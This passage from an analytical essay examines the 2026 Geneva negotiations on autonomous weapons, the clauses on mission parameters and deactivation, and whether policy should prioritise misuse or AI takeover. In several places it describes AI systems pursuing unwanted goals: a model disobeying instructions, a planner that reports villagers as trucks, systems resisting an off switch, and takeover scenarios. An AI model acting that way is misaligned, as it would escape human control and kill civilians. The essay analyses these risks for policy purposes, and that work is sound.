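| No significant change to mission parameters without a human | Goal-seeking | Misses an unwanted goal that the system pursues within its parameters |
| Deactivation in time, or a self-destruct or similar device | Malfunction and goal-seeking | A murderer will not switch the weapon off |
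| Testing, training and legal reviews | Malfunction | A system may behave differently in war |
| Steps against biased data and over-trust in machines | Malfunction | States need only do as much "as possible" |
| Accountability and investigation of incidents | Misuse | Comes after the deaths |

The draft is firmest where it restates long-established law, flatly prohibiting inherently indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians. The limits on attacks, the rule on mission parameters and the duty to provide for deactivation appear in a list of things that states "should" do.

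The ban on unforeseeable effects depends on the circumstances of use, which makes it more useful than a list of forbidden machines. An army could send a truck-hunting drone along an empty desert road but not along a road to a market. The ban is weaker against unwanted goals. A system that learned to destroy every vehicle, because every exercise ended that way, would pass all its tests. Its commander would believe in good faith that its effects were predictable, until a ceasefire came and the system kept attacking.

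Limits on area, time and attacks reduce the harm from all three dangers. For malfunction, a simple estimate shows how:

expected mistaken attacks = civilian vehicles per hour × hours of operation × share that the software mistakes for trucks

If 50 civilian vehicles pass each hour and the software mistakes one in 200 for a target, a drone on an eight-hour patrol will attack two of them on average, if it has enough explosives. Cutting the patrol to one hour reduces the average to 0.25. A cap on the number of attacks also limits the damage that a system with an unwanted goal could do, as long as the system can't lift the cap.

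The limits work against misuse only if someone other than the attacker sets them. The militia commander who wants to empty the village could set the limits to a small area around the houses and one hour, and still carry out the attack. A manufacturer could build in a cap that users can't change, but the draft doesn't require it. The draft's list also leaves out the number of weapons, which matters because a thousand drones limited to one attack each can still kill a thousand people. The draft's general reference to the "scale of the operation" might cover that number.

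Under the deactivation clause, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. A drone without a radio link could therefore comply by carrying a timer. For a general AI model that directs a swarm, the clause omits the most important detail, that the model should not be able to access the off switch.

The draft does not address two lawful fleets that keep retaliating against each other. A cap on the number of attacks could stop the exchange, but only if each government set a low cap.

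### The clause on mission parameters

Under the December text, states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". The clause explicitly covers changes made through machine learning during use.

An instruction not to widen the search area would not satisfy the word "cannot", because a model can disobey an instruction, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 did in 3 of 25 replays. A separate navigation unit that disarms the weapon when it crosses a boundary would come much closer.

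The clause would still miss many unwanted goals, because a system can pursue them without changing any parameter. The interceptors that wait until their targets are above the rooftops stay within their area and shoot only at drones. The planner that reports the villagers it hit as trucks leaves its list of permitted targets unchanged. The clause is meant for machines that extend their task, but these machines do their assigned task in a way that serves the wrong aim. They would also have acquired that aim in training, before the mission had any parameters.

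In *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, Acheson (2026) recorded a complaint about the word "significantly" after a meeting in January. The word is a problem because small changes can add up. If a system widened its search area by 4% at a time, no single step would look significant, but 18 steps would double the area. The rules probably need some such word, since a drone that needed permission to fly around a storm would be of little use. The drafters could have kept this flexibility and avoided the problem by measuring the total change from what a human approved.

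Presenting a new draft on 3 September 2026, the chair explained that it now used "material" throughout because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Lawyers often call a change material if it would have affected someone's decision. Under that test, an investigator can ask specifically whether the commander would still have launched the weapon with the altered parameters. The test doesn't settle how to treat many small changes.

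By the evening of 4 September the clause had become paragraph 36(d), and Turkey put its own reading on the record. According to the United Nations transcript, the Turkish delegate said that the paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". This is reasonable for navigation but less clear for self-protection, which could mean either dodging a missile or firing at whatever aimed it. If a commander's general permission for a weapon to protect itself counts as a mission parameter, the weapon could attack things that nobody listed as targets and still comply with the paragraph.

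Three days earlier, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch had described the clause much more strictly. She told the group it ensured that only a human could change the target and mission parameters (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). The two readings would permit quite different weapons.

### What the United States and Russia had removed

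The chair made the first large cut in his own draft of 3 September, dropping the paragraph on making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He explained that some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the loss that morning. Cuba, Chile and New Zealand also regretted it in the afternoon session, according to a United Nations transcript, and Germany said for the record that any future negotiation should cover the subject.

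The lost paragraph was one of the few meant to stop dangerous weapons from reaching people who would misuse them, but it had serious gaps. It allowed states to keep, acquire or transfer small numbers of the forbidden weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, a loophole Acheson's report also notes. It also didn't cover drones that an army can lawfully use against tanks but a militia can reprogram to hunt people. Armenia and India wanted the group to address this diversion of weapons to unauthorised users.

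The larger changes came on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text in a closed meeting, with the UN cameras off and civil society observers outside. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations. According to 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), the changes came too fast for smaller delegations to keep up.

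They removed the requirement that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, a reference to ethical considerations, and a provision for humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. If that provision had applied to every target, it would have outlawed autonomous weapons, so it may have meant a review of the kinds of target. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that the final report dropped references to explainability, traceability, design and development. The final report also narrowed its legal scope from international law to international humanitarian law.

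These cuts affect the three dangers differently:

- Predictability and reliability mattered most for malfunction. They are the qualities that tests on the Patriot had found wanting before the 2003 war.
- Traceability would have helped against misuse, because investigators need records to show what a commander ordered.
- Design and development is where an unwanted goal gets into a system. Rules that begin when an army uses the weapon begin after the training that shaped it.
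- The narrower legal scope matters for seizing power. International humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so it doesn't protect demonstrators from a leader who sends drones against them in peacetime. Human rights law does.

The American and Russian delegations disagreed on some points. On 3 September Russia wanted the text to say that humanitarian law applies "regardless of the technology used". The American delegate objected that some rules, such as those for mines and incendiary weapons, do depend on the technology. He presented the American concerns as a technical effort to state the law accurately. That is fair for the point about mines, but it doesn't explain why a weapon need not be reliable.

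The group adopted the report, listed as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026), on 4 September. The report kept the characterisation in paragraph 25, the restrictions on weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law, and the principle that compliance requires human control and judgement. Neither Human Rights Watch nor the Washington Post mentions paragraph 36(d) in its account of the deletions. Austria's delegate later complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute to a text that had taken three years.

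### Control of the weapon or control of its effects?

The experts also argued for days about what control requires. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said this implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and couldn't work in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Israel pointed out that people can also exercise judgement beforehand, when they design the system, plan the mission and decide to activate it.

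The Red Cross delegate agreed with part of this. The delegate explained that humanitarian law doesn't necessarily require people to control the weapon directly, but does require them to control its effects in a particular attack. Limits on area and time are ways to do that in advance. This standard is sensible for a drone that only recognises shapes, because a commander who knows the error rate and the traffic can predict roughly what it will do. It is less reassuring for a system that plans, which may find a way to produce effects that nobody thought to limit.

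The chair's change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement" also matters here. Israel welcomed it because the old phrase could suggest that a person must supervise the weapon continuously. A delegate from Nottingham University wanted "human" restored before "control". Britain argued that human control is only one of several kinds of control a state may need. If so, an army could rely partly on one AI system to supervise another. That might be faster and more thorough than a tired officer, but both systems could share a flaw, and the officer would have to check two machines instead of one.

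Canada did not think an army had to apply all the listed control measures. The Red Cross insisted that all of them apply to every autonomous weapon and that states may vary only the details. Stop Killer Robots feared that states would read the list as "an optional menu". Sri Lanka objected to the words "as feasible" in a related paragraph, because an army in intense fighting could declare human judgement unfeasible. Mistakes are most likely at such times, and a planning system would have the most freedom then.

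### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC thought the July draft was good enough to start negotiations, but wanted two additions. Its August working paper, submitted before the final session, proposed a ban on developing or using weapons that people set off by their "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC also wanted states to use autonomous weapons only against "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships.

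Part of its case for protecting people from these weapons is the risk of error. It doubts that an autonomous weapon could attack people in realistic combat without a serious risk of breaking the law. The victims could include civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. The law also forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, known as "no quarter", and a weapon that can't recognise surrender may do that.

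The rest of the case concerns what people would do with such weapons. Police and border forces might use them, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The Red Cross also warns that armed groups might acquire or misuse them, and experience with other weapons supports that warning.

Violations of a ban of this kind are easier to prove than violations of the ban on attacking civilians. Investigators need only a weapon's target profile to show that it targets people, whereas they need to know what a person intended to show that he or she attacked civilians on purpose. The militia commander's drone would be illegal as soon as an engineer loaded the shape and heat of a human body, before anyone drew an area around a village. A manufacturer could not defend selling it by pointing to a lawful customer.

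The restriction to military objectives by nature would also have prohibited the Zaporizhzhia strike. A propane tank at a petrol station isn't military by nature, even if the station fuels an army, so an army could not lawfully use an autonomous weapon trained to find such tanks, whatever its commanders thought the station was for.

Armies have reasons to resist the ban. It would protect infantry on foot from autonomous weapons but not the crew of a tank, though all enemy soldiers are lawful targets. Many useful targets, including bridges, warehouses and the civilian pickup trucks that both sides drive in Ukraine, are military only because of how the enemy uses them. A commander could still attack them with other weapons, but a person would have to pick each target, and jamming might prevent that.

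Neither proposal would stop someone from changing the software. A drone that recognises trucks already has the camera and computer it needs to recognise people, so someone would only have to load a new target profile. The ban could still matter for the largest attacks, because an arms maker that can't legally design or test anti-personnel models will have fewer of them to lose or sell. The ban would help against goal-seeking only if the restriction to objects were built into hardware or software that a planning system couldn't alter. Otherwise the planner could relabel the villagers, as it did in the valley, and classify them as trucks.

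The Red Cross (ICRC) published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* on its law and policy blog on 3 December 2026, calling for states to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

### Does existing law suffice?

Russia argued the opposite when delegates met to prepare the Review Conference, a week after the experts had finished. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for preventive bans or restrictions. He added that such weapons could do less harm than others, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. A Reuters report from March, carried by ThePrint, lists the United States among the countries that also think existing law is enough. Turkey has said that the experts'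 work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

This case is strongest for deliberate misuse. Existing law already forbids armies to hunt civilians, and the UN investigators of the Kherson attacks found war crimes and crimes against humanity under that law. Russian forces committed those crimes, which makes the Russian delegate's professed confidence in existing law hard to accept. But the attacks also weaken the case of the treaty's supporters, since an army that ignores the old rule would probably ignore a new one.

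Existing law does less about malfunction. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters that other states see a gap in accountability, because the law places duties on states and individuals, not machines. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. If a commander honestly expected a drone to hit only trucks and it struck the farm trailer, a court may find that nobody committed a crime, even though the state may owe compensation. A court could enforce a specific duty to test the weapon, limit where it operates and keep records.

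Existing law's main protection against machines with their own goals is the legal review of new weapons. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to carry out these reviews. Turkey and the United States have not joined the protocol, though the United States conducts reviews anyway. A reviewer asks whether the weapon's use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The reviewer does not have to ask how the developers trained the system, or whether it might pursue a different aim when conditions change. A new treaty could require reviewers to ask these questions, but no version of the Geneva draft did.

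### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The experts recommended that the Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026, consider and endorse their text without deciding in advance whether it would become binding. They also recommended that the conference decide by consensus how the work would continue.

Support for a treaty had been growing. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By early September Human Rights Watch put the figure at 76, including 70 parties, which is a majority of the 128. Midway through the conference, 98 states backed a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. (The later count may include states that wanted a treaty but had not endorsed this draft.)

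Løvold (2026) describes two proposed timetables in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within 2027. On 23 October Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. That would have doubled the 30 days experts had already spent in formal meetings since 2024. Six days later 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

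Those majorities were not enough because the talks required consensus. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the Guardian reported that the talks ended just before five in the morning on 21 November, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. The seven countries pressing for a treaty within a year were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both the United States and Russia.

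The conference instead asked states to draft an instrument "by consensus". According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the experts will keep drafting until 2028, and their recommendation will determine whether the instrument is binding. Since they also work by consensus, any government that objects to a binding treaty can block one.

The verb "elaborate" in the Geneva mandate is not as weak as it sounds, because the UN committee that produced the 2024 cybercrime treaty was also told "to elaborate" a text. But that committee's instructions specified a convention, while the Geneva mandate calls only for an instrument, which could be a protocol, a political declaration or a list of good practices. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not settle what the experts had left open. Russia wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions" and got something close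 to that.

The delay affects the dangers unequally. Armies are already fielding simple autonomous weapons, so after two more years without new rules, people will have more of them to misuse. General AI models that direct weapons are still mostly prototypes, so the drafters can still write rules about training and planning before armies depend on these models. However, the September report removed the references to design and development that the drafters could have built on.

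### The Pentagon's own directive

US domestic rules cover some of what the country's diplomats had removed in Geneva. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target.

The directive mainly addresses malfunction. It aims to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things the commander didn't intend to hit. Weapons must undergo realistic testing. They must also work within the area and time commanders intend. If they can't, they must break off the attack or request an operator's input. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but weapons that defend a base or ship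 under an operator's supervision can be exempt. That exemption can cover systems like the Patriot, whose accidents show that supervision is not always enough.

The directive also covers misuse by people who have no authority over the weapon. It requires designers to include protection against tampering and cyberattack in proportion to the harm an intruder could do. It relies on the law of war and the chain of command to prevent misuse by people who do have authority, so it offers little protection against a leader who wants to use the weapons to keep power.

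The Pentagon's policy doesn't mention misalignment by name, but it applies the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for the ability to switch off systems that show unintended behaviour. It comes closer than the Geneva text to addressing the danger of machines with their own goals, because the principles cover development as well as use. However, the Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own policy.

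The Pentagon is now rewriting the directive. A national security memorandum that President Trump signed in June 2026 gave the department 90 days to do so. The government had not released a new version by late September, when the 90 days were ending, according to IANS and 凤凰网. 凤凰网 also points out that several provisions of the 2023 version resemble provisions dropped from the Geneva text. Officials who expected to change these rules at home may have been reluctant to accept them abroad, though nobody in the government has confirmed this.

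### What can a treaty do about people who ignore it?

Even the seven countries' treaty would have bound only the states that joined it. The nearest precedent is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and Russia has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine ban because they feared a Russian attack. Yet by then the legal trade in anti-personnel mines had almost stopped, even among countries outside the ban, and members had destroyed tens of millions of these mines.

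A treaty can therefore make a weapon scarcer without persuading its worst users to give it up. This would be harder with autonomous drones than with mines, which have few civilian uses. Drone parts are ordinary consumer goods, and export controls did not keep them from the Russian units in Kherson. Finished weapons made on large production lines would be easier to restrict than homemade ones, so a treaty would do more to prevent an attack with 100,000 drones than one with ten.

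Armed groups can't sign the treaty, although humanitarian law binds them when they are party to a conflict. The December draft covers them indirectly, by requiring states to prevent and suppress violations by anyone on territory under their jurisdiction. That could shut down a supplier or workshop in a country whose government cooperates, but it does little about a group that a state sponsors.

Compliance is also hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it chooses its own targets, and its owner could install the forbidden software after they leave. A treaty could require tamper-proof records of each attack, which would help investigators prove misuse later. But armies would be reluctant to show those records to outsiders, and the September text no longer includes traceability.

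A machine with its own goals would ignore the treaty too, and no court could punish it, but the rules apply to its owner, who doesn't want to lose control of it. A general who would break a rule that protects enemy civilians may follow one that stops his own weapons from disobeying him. He has less reason to follow it if the link that lets him recall his drones also lets the enemy jam them, or if testing would delay a system like one his rival has already fielded. If both armies want the safeguard but neither will accept the disadvantage first, a treaty can help by binding both at once, provided each can check that the other complies.

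## Which danger weapons policy should put first

The governments that agreed in November to keep drafting have until 2028, and the time they spend on one danger leaves less for the other. Some specialists would give nearly all of it to deliberate misuse. Others think machines with their own goals should come first because they could do far more damage, and others deny that anyone has to choose.

### Russell's case for misuse

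Stuart Russell has written a book about his worries over runaway AI, but when he discusses weapons, he talks almost entirely about what people would do with them. He told the news site Breaking Defense that full autonomy "creates cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction". Robotic tanks worry him less, because a new American tank costs around $9 million and there are far cheaper ways to destroy a city. Colleagues who work on drones had said that, as a class project, they could build a drone that enters a building, finds a particular person and kills them.

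On this view, misuse needs no new science. Russell (2022) recalls that arms control groups, including Human Rights Watch and 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners, expected autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years, while roboticists said "18 months, tops". Russell writes that all the component technologies existed by 2015. The roboticists were right about what a laboratory could build, but armies took roughly another ten years to start using such weapons in battle. An AI able to overpower humanity doesn't exist yet, and nobody knows exactly what it would take to build one.

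The threat of legal punishment can also deter people, but it can't deter software. A large attack needs engineers, parts dealers, shipping agents and bankers, most of whom don't want to kill anyone or go to prison. Deterring only those people can still shrink or delay the attack, even though a legal ban may matter little to those who give the orders, as Russia's conduct in Kherson shows.

Most of the evidence for misuse comes from piloted drones, which rules on autonomy don't cover, and this is the weak point in the case. Russell's argument therefore also rests on a forecast, but one that requires less extrapolation than the forecast of AI takeover, since it assumes only that a crime soldiers already commit would happen on a larger scale.

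### If an AI could take over anyway

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would put machines with their own goals ahead of everything else. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, he says that superhuman AI differs in kind from older threats such as nuclear weapons and pandemics, because training can leave a very capable system with drives that nobody chose.

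The best argument for this ranking is that people might not get a second chance. After an attack with 100,000 drones, the survivors could hunt down the attackers, improve their defences and rewrite the law. After the Tornado was lost, the Army could at least try to fix its procedures. If an AI overpowered everyone, nobody could correct the mistake. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the result as extinction or the loss of humanity's control over its own future. Waiting for a first clear accident may therefore mean acting too late.

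The results of deliberate misuse could also be permanent, because a ruler whose army never refuses an order might be impossible to remove.

Putting machines with their own goals first is awkward for weapons policy, because the more capable people expect such machines to be, the less weapons rules can do about them. A sufficiently capable AI would not need people to build weapons for it. It could pay or deceive people, break into networks and take over existing machines. A ban on drones that choose their own targets would still leave armies with remotely piloted ones, which an AI with access to the radio link could steer as easily as a human pilot does. People who would put this danger first mostly want governments to limit how companies develop AI.

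The argument is weaker for an AI that is barely able to beat its human opponents. Such a system might succeed if it could seize 50,000 armed drones on one network, but fail if it first had to persuade a manufacturer to build them. Weapons policy can matter in that case, but nobody knows whether an AI would ever be in that position, or how soon it would become more capable.

### Can the same work serve against both?

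The first reason to work on both dangers is that they share causes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, argues that AI can endanger humanity without pursuing goals of its own, because the political and social harm it does today makes other disasters more likely or harder to handle. Rivalry between armies fits this pattern. It leads them to stockpile drones that someone could misuse, and it gives governments a reason to hand planning to AI models before testing them properly.

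Deliberate misuse and machines with their own goals share some causes, so the same measure can sometimes reduce both dangers, as when two rivals slow their arms race. But a weapon that obeys perfectly protects people from a machine with its own goals while exposing them to misuse by whoever controls it. The case for addressing both dangers together therefore has to be made separately for each measure.

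Anthony Aguirre adds that governments can learn to handle AI in general by dealing with autonomous weapons. His 2020 essay, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, lists what the two problems have in common. In both, each side neglects safety for fear of coming second. Both involve secrecy and national governments. In both cases, early systems are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later ones because they are competent.

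Aguirre then argues that countries need practice at negotiating agreements on AI. An agreement on very capable AI would have to involve rival powers and their armed forces, but the bodies that now discuss AI, such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, leave out military matters to make agreement easier. Autonomous weapons looked like "the easiest possible opportunity" for a first success, because few companies were making money from the kinds a treaty might ban and the public disliked them. When AI researchers voted on principles for their field, the one opposing an arms race in autonomous weapons scored highest.

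One reader who objected to the essay thought there was at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AI would come from work on science, engineering or commercial services, and didn't see how a treaty about warfare would apply to it. The reader also feared that a weapons treaty would use up the goodwill that countries and companies had for any global rules on AI. Another thought that most new regulation does more harm than good, and that the Future of Life Institute had not shown that weapons regulation was an exception.

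Aguirre doubted that one agreement uses up the goodwill needed for the next, since it can make the next easier. Armies will have some policy on autonomous weapons whether or not a treaty exists, so doing nothing is also a choice. But Aguirre conceded that a sensible treaty on powerful AI would matter more than one on weapons, if governments had to choose between them.

### What thirteen years in Geneva taught

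Governments agreed in November 2013 to start talking about these weapons, so there is now a long record against which to check Aguirre's argument.

Some of the practice was useful. Diplomats and military lawyers described autonomous weapons by what the systems can do, not by what their designers intended, and drafted a clause against systems that change their own task. Anyone who writes rules for general AI will face both problems. Goodwill also seems to have lasted, at least among the willing, since support for a binding instrument kept growing.

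The other lesson is discouraging. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays the Guardian, reports that 50 states, among them France, Germany and Brazil, asked in October for a strict mandate to negotiate. Russia, the United States and Israel were among those who resisted a timetable, and Britain did not join the 50. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows what happened to the wording in the conference's last days:

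- By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal stood in square brackets, which mark text that someone disputes. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon the screen showed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room could explain.
- Overnight this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then an instrument without that presumption.
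- At about two in the morning the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had gone.

Delegates said quietly that Russia's head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. JURIST also reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, and that Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". Max Tegmark, who had argued alongside Aguirre and Russell in the "Slaughterbots" dispute, called it an "empty agreement".

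If autonomous weapons are the easiest case, thirteen years without a treaty suggest that the harder case will go worse. Supporters of the practice argument can dispute that conclusion in two ways.

They can blame the forum, where one government can block the rest. Løvold thinks states that want rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere, as they once did with anti-personnel mines. That could work for weapons, because a treaty can make a weapon scarcer even when some powers stay outside it. It would be much less useful for general AI, because a treaty without the United States and China would leave out the countries whose companies build the most capable models. Negotiating a weapons treaty without those two countries would therefore be poor preparation for negotiating one on general AI.

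They can also point out that governments have different motives in the two cases. An army resists rules for a weapon because it expects the weapon to help it win. No government expects to gain from an AI that escapes its control, so the failure in Geneva is weak evidence that the same governments would refuse rules against such an AI. But by the same reasoning, a success in Geneva would have been weak evidence that they would accept those rules, and Aguirre's argument depends on it being strong evidence.

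The Geneva talks have not kept up with the technology. When they began, no AI model could draft a military plan, but prototypes now do it within minutes.

The practice argument is a modest extra reason to regulate weapons, mostly for the experience of drafting rules. It isn't enough to justify weapons rules by itself, and it doesn't help decide which danger those rules should put first.

### The size of a danger and what weapons rules can do about it

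Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up how bad a danger is with how much a particular policy would reduce it. A simple formula separates them:

expected lives saved = chance of the catastrophe × deaths if it happens × share of the chance that the policy removes

The figures in the table are invented for illustration. They compare one very large drone attack with an AI takeover over the same period.

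| | Deliberate misuse | Takeover by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the catastrophe | 10% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| Expected deaths without the policy | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Share of the chance that weapons policy removes | 20% | 0.01% |
| Expected lives saved | 2,000 | 100 |

On these figures, takeover is 100 times as great a danger as misuse, yet weapons policy saves 20 times as many lives by working on misuse. This is because policy can prevent a much larger share of the deaths from misuse. Similarly, a town's fire brigade may be right to spend its money on ladders even if it agrees that an earthquake would kill more people than house fires.

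The ranking reverses if weapons policy removes more than 0.2% of the chance of takeover, because 0.2% of a million is 2,000. That is a very small number to base a policy on. Suppose that 2% of the ways an AI could take over depend on military autonomous weapons, and that good rules would close off a tenth of those ways. The rules would then remove exactly 0.2% of the chance. The people most afraid of takeover, who believe a superhuman AI could do without such weapons, have to put the 2% much lower, so they have the least reason to use weapons policy against it.

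For misuse, the number of deaths depends mostly on the price of drones and their success rate, which engineers and investigators could measure better than they have so far. The chance of an attack is harder to estimate because nobody has carried out one of this size, but intelligence services can at least count stockpiles, purchases and failed plots. The nearest guide for estimating the 20% is the record of the mine ban.

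For takeover, only the number of deaths has an obvious limit, which is the number of people alive. The estimate of its chance rests on opinion. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI could lead to outcomes such as human extinction, which isn't quite the same event as a takeover. Using that figure in the table raises the expected deaths to 50 million, and the 0.01% cut then saves 5,000 lives, more than the work on misuse. But nobody has any data on the size of the cut, and an honest analyst could enter 0.0001% or 1% instead.

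Some people would also count everyone who would never be born after an extinction. This makes the billion so much larger that even a tiny cut in the chance of takeover would be enough to put takeover first. But the same reasoning favors every other measure that might slightly reduce the chance of extinction, including many that have nothing to do with weapons, so it gives no special reason to fight takeover through a weapons treaty.

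The table also wrongly treats each policy as aimed at one danger. Drafters choose between clauses, and one clause can reduce both dangers. For example, a rule that removes 20% of the chance of misuse and does nothing about takeover would save 2,000 expected lives. A rule that removes 15% of the chance of misuse and 0.1% of the chance of takeover would save 2,500 (1,500 from misuse and 1,000 from takeover). A requirement to keep the off switch where the model can't reach it would take only days to draft, and armies have their own reasons to want it, so it could deserve a place in the text even if the chance of takeover is very small. A weapons treaty built mainly around takeover would be much harder to justify, because it would give up a benefit that people can check for one that they can't.

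### Does talk of rogue machines distract from present harm?

Critics of the fear of runaway AI often say that it does damage merely by taking up attention. In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and replies that the bigger the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. The House of Lords has also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That article also argues that wealthy countries unfairly overlook people already suffering in poorer countries while worrying about future suffering.

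*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into three questions to check for each supposed effect: whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it draws attention away from present harm. For example, some claim that such talk has fed hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more worried about existential risk.

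Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the last step directly in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. They registered their hypotheses beforehand. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with short lead texts about AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

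Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and in the first experiment that concern rose slightly. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a possible sign of distraction. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. In every condition, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

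This is good evidence that a frightened public doesn't forget about present harm. It gives weaker support to the title claim of *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that welcomed the study, because the rise in concern about immediate harms largely faded in the third experiment. Participants also read only a handful of headlines once, whereas a news cycle can last for months. The harms studied weren't drone attacks, either. Hoes put the finding carefully in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

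Survey participants can become more worried about AI takeover and stay just as worried about drones, but diplomats have a fixed amount of meeting time to divide between topics. Under the timetable that the Peruvian ambassador proposed in October, negotiators would have had 15 days a year, or about 90 hours at the usual six hours a day. If each of the 128 parties spoke for three minutes on a new topic, that topic would take more than a full day. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes the same distinction between individuals and institutions. It finds that the Zurich result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to official agendas, funding and the attention of regulators.

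The idea of machines taking over has distracted at least one senior official from the danger of misuse. Russell told Crowder in 2017 that he had met a very senior official at the US Defense Department to talk about weapons that people might misuse. The official replied that his experts saw no risk of such weapons taking over the world like Skynet. This was only one meeting, and the official probably got the idea more from films than from researchers.

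The record in Geneva doesn't suggest that negotiators spent much time on rogue machines. They spent the long closed sessions in September and November disputing how strong the rules should be. According to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), they were considering a non-binding deal by the time the November talks ran into overtime. So far, opposition from powerful states has hindered the talks far more than any interest in runaway AI, though distraction might become a real problem if someone proposed a whole chapter on AI takeover.

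Campaigners have a different reason to be careful about how they describe the danger. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that try to influence public debate, conclude that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, misjudge exponential growth, and see no link to their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern. A campaigner who wants weapons to have an off switch that the model can't tamper with may therefore win more support by describing a swarm that keeps attacking after a ceasefire than by describing the end of humanity.

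### Work that doesn't need a treaty

Governments can also act without waiting for one another. The United States largely favours leaving controls to each state, and Bot Mutiny reports that the Pentagon has set up its own working group on autonomous weapons. Almost any government can do three kinds of work that reduce different dangers.

| Measure | Deliberate misuse | Machines with their own goals | Malfunction |
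|---|---|---|---|
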